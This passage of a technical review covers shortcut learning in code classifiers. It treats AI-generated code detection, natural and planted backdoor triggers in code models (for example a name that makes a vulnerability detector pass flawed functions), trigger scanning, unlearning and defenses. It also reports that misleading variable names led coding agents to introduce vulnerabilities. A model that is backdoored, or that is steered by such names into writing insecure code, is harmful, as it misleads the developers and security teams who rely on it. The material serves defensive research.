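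Most of the fall therefore seems to come from what the classifiers learned from this training set. Some of what they learned was superficial, since the UCSC team's macro F1 on validation was still 0.946 when they reduced the input from 512 tokens to 64. But the classifiers learned from indentation, length, syntax and leftover Markdown as well as keywords, and we can't tell from the published scores how much each contributed to the fall. Measuring each contribution would require controlled edits like those Rahman and colleagues made to vulnerable functions, with the language, domain and class balance held fixed.

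### Naming the model

In the competition's second subtask, classifiers had to label each snippet as human-written or as the work of one of ten language-model families. Human code made up 88.4% of the training data. The UCSC team's plain CodeBERT classifier reached an accuracy of 88.4% and a macro F1 of 0.086, the same scores a program would get by labeling every snippet "human". Giving rare classes more weight in training raised macro F1 to 0.345 on validation.

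On the official test, the organizers' CodeBERT baseline scored 0.229, Skurla and colleagues 0.396, and Ispas and Nisioi 0.422, which ranked seventh of 34. Ispas and Nisioi's models recognized human-written code well but often confused code from one model family with code from another. The UCSC paper suggests that the families produce similar code because they were trained on much the same public code.

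Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026), who came fifth, found in *WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13* that comments and other ordinary text in a snippet also helped to identify the model family. Inside their fine-tuned network, human-written snippets clustered by programming language, while the model families overlapped. The network therefore retained much more information about the language than about which model generated the code.

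A third subtask added two classes: code written partly by a person and partly by a model, and machine-generated code meant to pass as human-written. Skurla and colleagues scored 0.686, against 0.481 for the CodeBERT baseline, and came fifth of 32. The mixed class was the hardest for their system, which often labeled such code as fully machine-generated.

### Two typical errors

The UCSC paper describes one error of each kind. Its system labeled this human-written function as machine-generated:

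```python
def solve(n, arr):
    return sorted(arr)[:n//2]
```

It also labeled a GPT-4 function much like the following one as human-written:

```python
# Adds up every value in the list
def add_all(values):
    result = 0  # start at zero
    for value in values:
        result += value
    return result
```

According to the paper, the first function was flagged because it is terse and has no comments, while the second passed because it resembles a tutorial written by a person. Yotkova and colleagues and Khamitov found the reverse, that explanatory comments were a sign of machine-generated code. Both can be true if the UCSC system learned a different rule from the same data, or if these two functions are exceptions to its usual behavior. Two examples can't show which explanation is right, and the paper doesn't report what happens when a comment is added to the first function or removed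 from the second.

The first function also shows a limit that no training method can remove. It is two lines long, and a language model could easily produce the identical text, so it may be impossible to tell from code this short whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Students, applicants and reviewers

The detector that Subhiksha G and colleagues trained had an F1 of 0.99 on familiar data but flagged 89% of the human code in the test sample. A teacher who reads only the F1 score will probably trust the detector's verdicts. At the 89% rate, the teacher would wrongly accuse 178 students in a class of 200 who all did their own work. The real number should be far lower because Python homework is closer to the training data than production code is, but the teacher can't know it without a labeled sample of work from the same course.

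The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A student who habitually writes terse code without comments may be flagged on one assignment after another, and the repeated flags will look like confirmation. The UCSC paper warns that false positives may disproportionately affect people whose style differs from the training data. Beginners could be such a group, since solutions to algorithmic problems are not typical beginners' code.

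Job applicants have the same problem with less chance to respond, because an employer may reject them without giving a reason. Hiring tests often use algorithmic problems, which helps, but the applicant may choose a language that was rare in the detector's training data. One of Ispas and Nisioi's models, CodeT5+, misclassified about 38% of the JavaScript snippets in their labeled subset.

Security reviewers have a different reason to want to know where code came from. Khamitov cites research in which 35% of the snippets generated by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, contained vulnerabilities. A reviewer could use a detector to decide which code gets an extra check. A false alarm then means only some extra reading, so more false alarms are acceptable here than in a disciplinary hearing. Misses are worse, because a flawed snippet classified as human-written would skip the check. Reviewers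 also work with production code, which the competition's training data did not include. In *AICD Bench*, a larger benchmark, Orel (2026) describes the performance of current detectors as "far below practical usability", particularly when the data change or when people and models have written the code together. Even a correct classification would not establish whether the code is vulnerable, since people write vulnerable code too.

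## Tokens that flip a verdict, by accident or by design

A name that changes the verdict on one program may have no effect on another, whereas a trigger is a token or token sequence that moves many programs to the same label. Attackers can plant triggers in a classifier, but triggers also arise during ordinary training.

### Planted and natural triggers

To plant a trigger, an attacker poisons the training data by adding the trigger to some examples and giving them all the same label. The finished classifier behaves normally until the trigger appears. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, give the example of a vulnerability detector that passes flawed functions if they contain the name `testo_init`. Tests on ordinary code would not reveal the problem, because such code doesn't contain that name. *Semantically-Equivalent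 Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) chooses triggers that are rare in this way. According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), planted triggers in code models worked every time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

Natural triggers are triggers that a model picks up in normal training, without anyone planting them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models from the internet, mostly for images and text. They found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. In one movie-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the label of 90% of the test reviews. Scanners built for planted triggers found at most 65 in the same models.

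In the invented naive Bayes model with equal priors, adding a `print` call changes the verdict on every flagged script to benign, so `print` is a natural trigger.

### Scanning a model for triggers

Trigger inversion is a defender's scan that works backward from a trained model. The defender needs the model and a small set of clean programs, but not the training data or any knowledge of the trigger. For each label y, the scan searches for the token sequence t with the lowest value of

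L(t, y) = average over programs x of loss(f(x + t), y)

Here f is the classifier, and x + t is program x with the sequence t inserted, for example as a variable name. The loss is small when the classifier gives label y a high probability, so a low average means t pushes most programs toward y. If one label is much easier to reach than the others, someone may have planted a trigger for it.

CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences, far too many to try. Sun and colleagues therefore keep only tokens that could plausibly form a name, and guide the search with the model's gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes.

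The usual measure of a trigger's strength is the attack success rate:

attack success rate (%) = 100 × (programs that change to the target label when they contain the trigger) / (programs that had a different label before)

If imports and print calls are independent within each class, the model in the naive Bayes example flags 615 of the 2,000 scripts. Adding a print call changes all 615 verdicts, a rate of 100%. Adding the network import changes 785 of the 1,385 benign verdicts, or 57%. The rate counts all changed verdicts, including corrections. Of the 615 flagged scripts, 75 were harmless, so adding a print call corrected their verdicts.

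### Natural triggers in code models

In *Securing Code Understanding* (June 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues ran this kind of scan on normally trained code models in 44 scenarios. They tested CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder with 12 target labels each, and two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, with four each. The tasks were vulnerability detection, code search, code summarization and code repair. The table shows the attack success rates for vulnerability detection on Devign.

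| Model | "Safe" changed to "vulnerable" | "Vulnerable" changed to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18% | 57% |
| CodeT5 | 3% | 10% |
| UniXcoder | 62% | 74% |

Planted triggers reached nearly 100% on all three models. The natural ones were weaker, but they worked better in the more dangerous direction, where a flagged function passes as safe. (The paper's formula divides by all clean programs. The denominator must be narrower, as in the formula above, because UniXcoder's two rates add up to more than 100%.)

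These detectors were only 60% to 66% accurate, close to the 63% that Risse and colleagues got from word counts, so many of the changed verdicts were probably wrong before the edit. Chen and colleagues compared triggers with random tokens only for search and summarization, so some of the changes in the table may come from the renaming itself, whatever the new name.

In code search, a model ranks snippets by how well they match a query, and a trigger is a name that raises a snippet's rank. For the query "Read credentials from file", CodeBERT ranked a snippet with a hard-coded secret sixth. Renaming its variable `path` to `filename` moved it to second. Any developer might make that change, and at the higher rank more people will copy the insecure code.

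Triggers for summarization and repair were much weaker, with success rates between 1% and 22%. StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder averaged 5% and 7% on summarization, about the same as CodeBERT's 6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that making models larger doesn't remove the problem, but the versions tested have only about a billion parameters each, which is small by current standards.

### Is the training data to blame?

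For search and summarization, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. For each code token, they computed x, the share of its occurrences that appear with the target word, and then z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x over all tokens. They call a token biased if z is above 3. Each of the six triggers they list contains at least one biased token, such as `filename` (z = 6.5).

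Removing the biased token weakened the triggers far more than removing other parts. In one test, snippets with a full five-part trigger ranked 31% of the way down the results on average, compared with 41% when `filename` was removed from the trigger. But the five tokens with the highest z, used without the rest of a trigger, did only slightly better than random tokens.

Adding a single word to English text can flip a classifier's verdict. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) tested a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked", the words most strongly associated with contradictions, cut accuracy on sentences that did follow to between 1% and 4%. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) tested a classifier of unfair contract terms and found that words chosen from counts in the training data worked as triggers,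 though less well than words found by optimization.

Chen and colleagues retrained CodeBERT for vulnerability detection, changing one of seven training settings at a time, and the triggers' success rate stayed around 40%.

The evidence for dataset bias is weaker than it looks. In all six triggers, the biased token is a form of the target word or contains it, as with `Write` for "write" and `filename` for "file". A model that connects a variable named `Write` with the word "write" has learned what the name means. Its summary is wrong if the function reads instead, but this is the problem with misleading names that Shen and colleagues describe, and not necessarily a quirk of the dataset. Chen and colleagues also removed tokens from the triggers, not the training data. Retraining without the biased examples would test the cause more directly. They call dataset bias "one of the causes" in their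 results section and "the primary cause" in their conclusion, but their experiments support only the first claim.

Transfer between models gives some further support. Triggers transferred better between models fine-tuned on the same dataset than between models of the same design fine-tuned on different datasets, one in Python and one in Java. Chen and colleagues also scanned a small model trained to imitate GPT-3.5. They tried to cause four changes in GPT-3.5's summaries, such as "open" becoming "close", but only one carried over from the small model, with a success rate of 12%.

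### How natural are natural triggers?

The name fits `filename`, which appears in 9,218 (3.7%) of the Python training functions, but it fits other triggers badly. For one of the vulnerability detectors, the scan produced a five-part identifier that a developer would be unlikely to write. Of Devign's 27,318 functions, 2,867 contain the most common part, 312 the second, 7 the third, 2 the fourth, and none the fifth. The detector therefore can't have learned from Devign to associate the fifth part with safe code. It may have learned something related in pre-training, or the search may have found a combination that pushes the network's output toward "safe".

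Chen and colleagues point out that a GitHub search found about 27,000 C files and 28,000 C++ files that contain all five parts. But five words scattered through a long file are very different from the same words joined in one name, and the paper itself calls this trigger "an adversarially crafted pattern".

Chen and colleagues argue that the natural triggers the scan finds differ in origin from universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes, found by optimization, that make a model misclassify many inputs. In their account, a universal perturbation exploits a model's sensitivity and need not be meaningful, whereas a natural trigger comes from features of the training data that the model has adopted as shortcuts. If so, the scan only reveals a weakness that the model already had.

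This describes `filename` well. For the five-part name, it assumes that the training data contain a matching shortcut. Chen and colleagues need to show this, because the scan minimizes the same loss whether or not such a shortcut exists. Sun and colleagues, who built the scanner, acknowledge that its search method is prone to returning ordinary adversarial perturbations, and they added a step to make this less likely. In *PELICAN*, a study of models for compiled code, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) say that natural backdoors and universal perturbations are similar in nature. They chose the word "backdoor" to "raise the alert level".

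Planted triggers are also hard to distinguish from natural ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show that adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary image classifier label the whole photo "tennis ball". They also planted a natural-looking trigger by adding hats to training pictures of cats. They argue that no method can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

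*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) assumes that the tokens of a planted trigger have no strong link to the target label in ordinary text, so its scan for planted triggers gives low priority to tokens that do. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also blacklists some tokens during its search. These methods help find planted triggers, but a scan could set aside a word like "tomatoes".

Chen and colleagues count legitimate evidence of a vulnerability, such as a call to C's unsafe copying function `strcpy`, as a natural trigger only if the model relies on it abnormally. They set no threshold for abnormal reliance and accept that the boundary is not always clear.

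### Which defenses worked

Chen and colleagues tested five defenses designed for planted triggers. The table gives the attack success rates of natural triggers in vulnerability detection, averaged over both directions.

| Defense | Method | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | Drops training examples that form a small, separate group inside the network | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
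| KillBadCode | Drops training examples with tokens that make the code less predictable | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | Limits overfitting during training | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | Removes suspicious tokens from the input | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | Fine-tunes the finished model to break the link between scanned triggers and labels | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Natural triggers give defenses that look for anomalies little to detect. In the last layer of CodeBERT, planted triggers moved programs' vectors by 7.8 units on average, enough to form a separate cluster. Natural triggers moved them by 2.8 units, which left them among the vectors of normal programs.

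Unlearning was by far the most effective defense for CodeBERT and UniXcoder, and accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. CodeT5 had little to unlearn. Unlearning hurt performance more in code search, where a standard measure of ranking quality fell by 2.5 to 4.6 points out of 100.

The test favors unlearning because the same scanner supplied the triggers for both removal and testing. Chen and colleagues reply that unlearning also did better than methods unrelated to the scanner, but those methods had no list of triggers to work from. A new scanner in the same paper excludes the tokens of each trigger it finds and searches again. For triggers that change "vulnerable" to "safe" in CodeBERT, this raised the share of distinct tokens from 21% to 93%, so the older scan had probably missed many triggers. Chen and colleagues warn that a trigger the scan misses could work almost as well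 after unlearning as before.

Experiments with image classifiers show the same risk for planted triggers. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied defenses that reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, but other triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Consequences for a security team

A detector's verdict can depend on names that developers change for good reasons. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) measured this on FFmpeg and QEMU, the two projects in Devign. In a random split of the data, renaming identifiers in the test functions made the detectors worse at ranking vulnerable functions above safe ones. F1 at a fixed threshold could change sharply even when the ranking declined only gradually. Renaming a variable doesn't remove a flaw, so if an alarm disappears after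 a rename, someone should still look at the code.

Coding agents are also sensitive to variable names. *NameTrap* (2026) tested whether these names could lead six agents to introduce vulnerabilities. The average success rate was 31% with names chosen to mislead, 12% with random names and 7% with neutral ones. The names may not have caused some of the vulnerabilities in the last two groups.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer's typing error could match a trigger, but they did not measure how often this happens. It seems very unlikely with the five-part name, but a developer could match a common word such as `filename` without making a typing error.

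Models trained on the same public data can also share a weakness, which makes it less useful to check one model's verdict with another. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4% of flaws, but if they learned the same shortcuts, they could miss as many as 20%. Many vulnerability detectors use BigVul or Devign, so they are likely to share training data. It is unknown how far natural triggers carry over between vulnerability detectors, because Chen and colleagues tested transfer only for search and summarization. The triggers in *PELICAN* also worked on two closed-source commercial tools for analyzing compiled programs.

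## Ways to reduce reliance on keywords, and their costs

Developers can weaken a misleading keyword at four points: when they collect the training data, when they prepare code for the classifier, during training, and when they turn a score into a verdict. (Unlearning, which repairs a finished model, appears in the previous section.)

### The training data

The most direct remedy is to make the token equally common in both classes. In the invented collection of 2,000 scripts, 100 malicious and 500 benign scripts contain a print call. The team could search for more malicious scripts that print, or it could count each of the 100 it already has five times and each of the other 900 malicious scripts 5/9 times. With this weighting, both classes have a total of 500 scripts with a print call and 500 without, so naive Bayes gives the call a weight of zero.

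The drawback is that 100 scripts now carry half of the malicious class's total weight, so any other trait they share has more influence on the classifier. The standard formula for the effective number of examples with weights w, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 360 here. Estimates from the 1,000 malicious scripts are therefore only about as reliable as estimates from 360 equally weighted ones.

Weighting also requires the team to know which token to suspect. Taking both classes from the same source helps against shortcuts that nobody has identified, but it may make the classifier look worse. In the Android experiment by Arp and colleagues, recall fell when both classes came from Google Play.

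More realistic data can help even when nobody knows which features were misleading. *One Detector Fits All* describes a gradient boosting model trained on about 6,600 PyPI packages from a research collection. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 95% of the malicious packages in held-out parts of that collection, but only 68% of those uploaded to PyPI over 80 days in late 2024. The researchers added packages from those 80 days to the training data and tested both versions of the model on 37 days of uploads from spring 2025. The original version had 68% recall and 15.6% precision on these uploads, and the retrained version had 77% recall and 17.5% precision.

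Someone has to label such data, and a package that no scanner has flagged may still be malicious. To keep undetected malware out of the benign class, the researchers used only packages with at least an average score on SourceRank, a measure of how established a package is. This could bring back a bias against tiny new packages, which caused most of the false alarms in the detector by Ladisa and colleagues.

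Duplicates are a problem because attackers often publish the same code under many names. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, found only 2,283 distinct malicious snippets in 8,543 malicious PyPI packages. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of packages to training and 20% to testing, a test package from a campaign of five nearly identical packages has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one near-copy in the training set. The classifier can then recognize it without learning anything about malware in general.

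The developer can keep one package per campaign or put each campaign entirely on one side of the train-test split. The same approach works for software projects, authors and programming languages. The developer can also test only on code written after a certain date. Templates have to be removed from the files, as Arp and colleagues did with unused contest code. A stricter split helps the developer choose the version that will do best on new code, but it doesn't improve the classifier itself.

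### The code the classifier receives

Delexicalization replaces names, strings and numbers with generic placeholders. The three-line script from the first section becomes:

```python
import ID
ID = ID.ID(STR)
ID(ID.ID)
```

Removing names from Python code eliminates `print` as well as `requests`, because Python treats both as names. The keyword `import`, the punctuation and the number of lines remain. A classifier that receives only this version can't use the `print` call as a shortcut, but it can still use length.

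It also can't tell what the script does. A script that runs a system command and displays the result could have exactly the same three lines. In vulnerability detection, the placeholders can remove the flaw itself. The earlier example, which copies 40 bytes into a space for 10, becomes:

```c
char ID[NUM];
ID(ID, ID, NUM);
```

The repaired version, which has space for 40, becomes the same text, so no classifier can label the two versions differently.

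A milder version of delexicalization replaces only the names the programmer chose and keeps those of library functions. The classifier can then still distinguish reading a file from deleting one, but it can also still use library imports as shortcuts. Even the chosen names can be useful, since tests by Shen and colleagues showed lower accuracy with placeholders. Delexicalization therefore suits tasks in which names are mostly misleading, but is a poor choice when a function's name is the main clue to what it does.

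Deobfuscation instead tries to restore information. *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) presents JSimplifier, a tool that deobfuscates JavaScript in three stages. It first repairs malformed code so that a parser can read it. It then analyzes the code to undo known kinds of obfuscation, and runs some parts in an isolated environment to recover values that appear only during execution. Finally, a language model gives the variables readable names. On a set of scripts with several layers of obfuscation, the tool reduced a standard measure of code length by 88%.

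That figure measures how much simpler the code became, not whether a classifier made fewer mistakes on it. The last stage could also mislead classifiers, because a language model guesses the new names. If it names a harmless function `steal_data`, a classifier that relies on names will probably treat that name as evidence of malice.

### Slicing

A detector can also examine only part of the code, selected by taint-based slicing. This method starts with a list of sources, where sensitive or untrusted data enter a program, and sinks, where data can do damage, such as a function that runs a command or sends a web request. A slicing tool traces the data from each source and keeps only the statements on a path to a sink. For example, it removes a call that reads a file if the file's contents never reach a sink.

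Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) applied code slicing to npm packages in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*. Their slices kept 74% of the lines with sensitive calls in malicious packages and 9% of those in benign ones. DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter language model, then scored each slice from 0 to 1, and they classified a package as malicious if any slice scored at least 0.8.

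| Input | Median tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code, in pieces of 500 tokens | 3,594 | 87% | 56% | 0.68 |
| Slices based on control flow | 358 | 96% | 60% | 0.74 |
| Taint-based slices | 228 | 96% | 73% | 0.83 |

The published counts imply that taint-based slicing reduced the false positive rate from about 11% to 4%. (The paper also reports an accuracy of 87%, but its precision and recall imply 83%.)

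These results cover only the 2,537 packages in which the slicer found a path. It found no path in 44% of the malicious packages and 67% of the benign ones, often because the code built its function calls at runtime. If a registry accepted all the packages in which the slicer found no path, recall would fall from 73% to 41%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deobfuscating these packages or running them in isolation. They also excluded packages that contained only a `package.json` file, although some npm attacks consist entirely of install commands in that file.

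### CASHEWS

CASHEWS, the preprocessor by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, combines deobfuscation and slicing. It prepares npm files for a language model in four steps:

1. It decodes hidden strings repeatedly, because one layer of encoding may contain another.
2. It separates the file into units, such as bundled third-party modules and programs stored as strings.
3. It removes code that can't run or doesn't affect a sensitive operation, unless the file is too complex to analyze safely.
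4. It shortens long strings and lists, and replaces very long names with short ones such as `var_1`.

The first step, decoding the code, can correct a misleading impression by providing evidence of what the code does. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged one obfuscated package to be "likely a legitimate commercial library". After decoding, it reported that a function named `validateLicense` sent system information and license credentials to a fixed web address.

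In another case, CASHEWS couldn't decode a compressed string and only shortened it, yet the same model's malice score rose from 0.3 to 0.9. The higher score was correct, since the package was malicious, but the model had received less of the program than before, so its verdict evidently depended on how the code looked.

The tests don't show that decoding reduces false alarms, although it should also prevent ones like that for `@kittycad/lib`, the harmless package with its own code in Base64. On large files, the false positive rate was between 0% and 1.2% without CASHEWS. With CASHEWS, it did not fall in any setting, and it rose to as much as 2.9% when the scanner examined the three most suspicious units of files that were still too long.

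The tool mainly helped find malware in large files, and the gain did not always extend to smaller ones. On the full collection of 4,884 files, the share of malware that GPT-5.6 Luna missed in a three-stage scanner rose from 9.5% to 13.2% with the tool. Preprocessing took a median of 30 seconds per large file but reduced the net cost of analysis by 35% because the model processed fewer tokens. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues conclude that the tool is mainly suitable for large files.

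Preprocessing can also create new shortcuts. CASHEWS skips slicing if it finds no sensitive operation, which happened in 609 benign files and 125 malicious ones. It also skips slicing if a sensitive operation could lead to code generated at run time, which happened in 28 benign files and 205 malicious ones. A classifier trained on the output might learn to recognize whether slicing took place.

### Training with three views

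The system in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* keeps the names but penalizes the classifier for depending on them. During training, it receives each snippet in three versions, or views: the original, a delexicalized copy, and a "mixed" copy in which the software has sometimes inserted ordinary text. The training algorithm minimizes

L = L_CE + λ · SymKL(p, q_delex) + (λ/2) · SymKL(p, q_mixed)

- L_CE, the cross-entropy, measures the error on the label. For one snippet, it is −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.
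- p contains the classifier's probabilities for "human" and "machine" on the original snippet. q_delex and q_mixed contain its probabilities on the other two views.
- SymKL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. In its usual form, it is the sum of (p − q) · ln(p/q) over the classes, which is zero if the two views get the same probabilities.
- λ sets how much disagreement counts compared with a wrong label. The mixed view has half the weight of the delexicalized one.

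Suppose a snippet is machine-generated, and the classifier assigns that label a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.6 on the delexicalized view and 0.8 on the mixed view. The cross-entropy is 0.11, and the two disagreements are 0.54 and 0.08. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.11 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.40. Most of this comes from the drop in probability when names are removed, so training pushes the classifier toward features that the original and the delexicalized view share.

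The system also hides a random 15% of the tokens during training, so the classifier can't depend on any single keyword being present. For a new snippet, it averages the scores from the three views. The paper describes this as adding no overhead, but the network has to process three inputs instead of one.

It is unclear how much the consistency loss contributed to the system's high test score. Removing it lowered F1 by 0.5 points on validation data, where names were still reliable. According to the paper, the effect should be larger on the new languages and domains, but it reports no such comparison. The loss also can't discourage a shortcut that remains in every view, such as snippet length.

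### Causal training

Rahman and colleagues used a formula from causal statistics to reduce the influence of names on vulnerability detectors:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, M) · P(M)

Y is the label, x is the function under test, and M stands for the spurious features, here the names of variables and library functions. The sum runs over different sets of names. The "do" on the left means that the formula gives the probability of each label if someone had set the code to x, independently of the author's habits. An ordinary classifier estimates P(Y | X = x), which also reflects any tendency of certain authors to use certain names and make certain mistakes.

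For example, suppose there are only two naming styles, and both are equally common. A classifier gives a function a 90% probability of being vulnerable when it combines the code with the first style, and 40% with the second. The adjusted probability is the average, 65%, whichever style the function actually has.

In practice, the method works as follows:

1. CodeBERT or a similar network turns each training function into a vector.
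2. The software pairs it with another function that has the same label and shares some of its suspicious names. The first four layers of the network turn this second function into a vector that represents M.
3. A small network learns to predict the label from both vectors. Because the two functions share names but not flaws, it should learn to take information about names from the second vector.
4. For a new function, the software draws 40 random functions from the training data, uses each in turn as M, and averages the 40 predictions.

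On ordinary test functions from Devign, the best variant raised CodeBERT's F1 from 0.61 to 0.66. On functions whose variables the researchers had given names typical of the opposite class, F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.58. Some variants lowered F1. On functions with misleading library calls, one reduced GraphCodeBERT's F1 from 0.47 to 0.35, while another raised it to 0.52.

The paper also reports improvements of up to 200% on an unfamiliar dataset. The 200% figure is for UniXcoder trained on BigVul and tested on Devign, where its F1 rose from 0.07 to 0.21. Labeling every Devign function vulnerable would give an F1 of about 0.65.

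The method requires someone to identify the spurious features in advance, and it assumes that the first vector contains the real cause of the flaw. Rahman and colleagues say they are not sure that it does. For many functions in these datasets, the vector can't contain the cause, because the flaw depends on code elsewhere in the program.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the training data includes examples altered to fool the classifier. *One Detector Fits All* rewrote malicious packages using six kinds of change that keep their behavior, including renaming, encoding strings and adding unused code. It searched automatically for the combination of changes that lowered the detector's score most, then retrained the detector with some of the rewritten packages, still labeled malicious.

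The table shows recall at a false positive rate of 1%. For the last row, both detectors were also trained on the live packages from late 2024.

| Test packages | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Research collection, rewritten | 24.3% | 86.8% |
| Research collection, unmodified | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| New uploads, late 2024 | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| New uploads, spring 2025 | 68.1% | 70.8% |
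| New uploads, spring 2025, with live training data | 77.3% | 83.3% |

The gain from adversarial training is large on rewritten packages but was small on real uploads. In late 2024, the adversarially trained detector found six more obfuscated malicious packages than the ordinary one, but two fewer plain ones. The loss on plain packages matters because they made up about three quarters of the malicious packages the two detectors found.

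Even the net gain of four packages is doubtful, because the researchers used these same uploads to choose how much adversarial data to train on. They tried ten amounts, from 10% to 100% of the rewritten packages, and only 20% beat ordinary training. Using all the rewritten packages reduced recall to 41%. The results from spring 2025 are stronger evidence because the researchers had already chosen 20%.

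### Fitting the edit instead of the task

A classifier can learn to handle the edits in its training data and still depend on surface features in general. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2024), Niklas Risse and Marcel Böhme added edited functions to the training data of vulnerability detectors. The detectors improved on functions with the same kind of edit, but the gain did not carry over to other kinds. Ren and colleagues found much the same when they retrained JavaScript detectors on the output of one obfuscator and tested them on the output of another.

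This objection applies to the 86.8% recall above. The search program chose new combinations of changes for the test, but only from the same six kinds used to train the detector.

The causal method may have a similar problem, because the variant that did best against misleading library calls in Devign was trained on examples with such calls inserted as code that never runs, almost exactly as in the test. A variant that only paired functions with similar calls did worse than ordinary training for one network and no better for another. But the match between training and test can't be the whole explanation, because the more successful variant also did well on unedited Devign functions and had little advantage on BigVul.

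A fairer test includes at least one kind of edit that was left out of training. If a detector was trained on renamed variables and added code, for instance, researchers should test it on reordered statements.

### Rules that use context

A rule can consider what happens before and after a call. Guo and colleagues compare two Python packages that three existing scanners flagged. Both packages prepare data for a web address and encode data in Base64. The harmless one, `gen_wrappers`, fetches an image from a server on the same computer and encodes it. The malicious one, `gmgeoip`, reads a system file, encodes the contents and sends them to an outside server.

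PyGuard learns from scanners' false alarms. Its developers ran four scanners on 18,137 packages and used a language model to describe each step in the flagged code, such as "create socket". Experts merged the descriptions into 327 types of action. An algorithm then searched for sequences of actions that occurred only in malicious code, only in benign code, or in both but at least 90% of the time in one. The final list has 304 sequences. If new code matches a sequence from only one class, PyGuard assigns that class. In unclear cases, a language model compares the code with similar earlier examples.

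On 4,757 test packages, PyGuard raised two false alarms and missed 19 malicious packages. GPT-4.1 without the sequences raised 115 false alarms. The researchers also used the sequences to check alarms from OSSGadget, the scanner based on text patterns. This reduced its false alarms from 2,000 to 192 but increased the number of malicious packages missed from 244 to 261.

Sequences carry more information than single words, but they can also be spurious. The search accepted sequences that occurred only twice. With classes of roughly equal size, about half of such rare sequences would belong to only one class by chance. The final selection reduces this risk by favoring sequences that cover many examples. Some of the action types also look like keywords. Two of them, `init_evil_class` and `init_grabber_class`, seem to come from names that malware authors chose.

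A context rule can also compare a call with the package's purpose. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes IntelGuard, a detector that searches security firms' reports for similar attacks and gives the experts' explanations to a language model. In one report, an npm package that posed as a library for Amazon's cloud storage took text from an image file and ran it as code. Such a library may need to read images, but it has no reason to execute them. In 58% of the explanations the researchers extracted, the experts argued that the code's behavior contradicted the package's purpose.

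IntelGuard had a false positive rate of 0.5% on PyPI packages, compared with 2.1% for a language model without the reports. On obfuscated packages, its accuracy was 96.5% and the other model's was 52.8%. The reports may not explain all of the difference, because IntelGuard used GPT-4.1-mini and the comparison used GPT-4o-mini. IntelGuard's published precision and recall also imply that it flagged about 4.3% of the obfuscated benign packages, more than eight times its usual rate.

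Both systems take a lot of resources to set up, and both depend on past attacks. PyGuard examines only Python code, so it missed malware in other file types and missed packages that imported their harmful code from another package.

### Human review

People can catch keyword errors by reading the flagged code. The more code a detector flags, the more malware reviewers can find, but the more time they need. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* shows this trade-off. In spring 2025, it scanned about 92,000 new PyPI releases, of which 216 were known to be malicious.

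| Allowed false positive rate | Malicious packages found | Precision | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 2.1% | 253 |
| 1% | 83% | 18.7% | 26 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 53% | 4.7 |
| 0.05% | 36% | 69% | 3.0 |

At 0.1%, the paper estimates about 15 minutes of review a week, which would fit the PyPI administrators' limit. The estimate includes one minute per false alarm and no time for correct alerts. But reviewers don't know in advance which alerts are false, so they would have to read all 33 alerts each week.

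A company that checks only the packages it uses can accept a much higher rate of false alarms. The researchers ran the detector at the 10% setting on 1,596 releases used by a large software company. It raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, or 1.2 a day. None of the packages came under attack in that time, so the trial could not measure recall.

### An evaluation protocol

Five tests can show whether a remedy has reduced a classifier's reliance on keywords:

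1. **Word-count baseline.** Train a simple model on word counts, using the same training and test data. If it scores almost as well as the classifier, the benchmark can't show that the classifier understands more than vocabulary.
2. **Unseen sources.** Keep whole projects, authors, malware campaigns or languages out of training, or test only on later code. Report this score next to the one from a random split.
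3. **Edits that keep behavior.** Rename variables, add harmless print calls and reorder independent statements, then count how many verdicts change. Include names typical of the opposite class, since random names may have little effect, and at least one kind of edit that was not in the training data.
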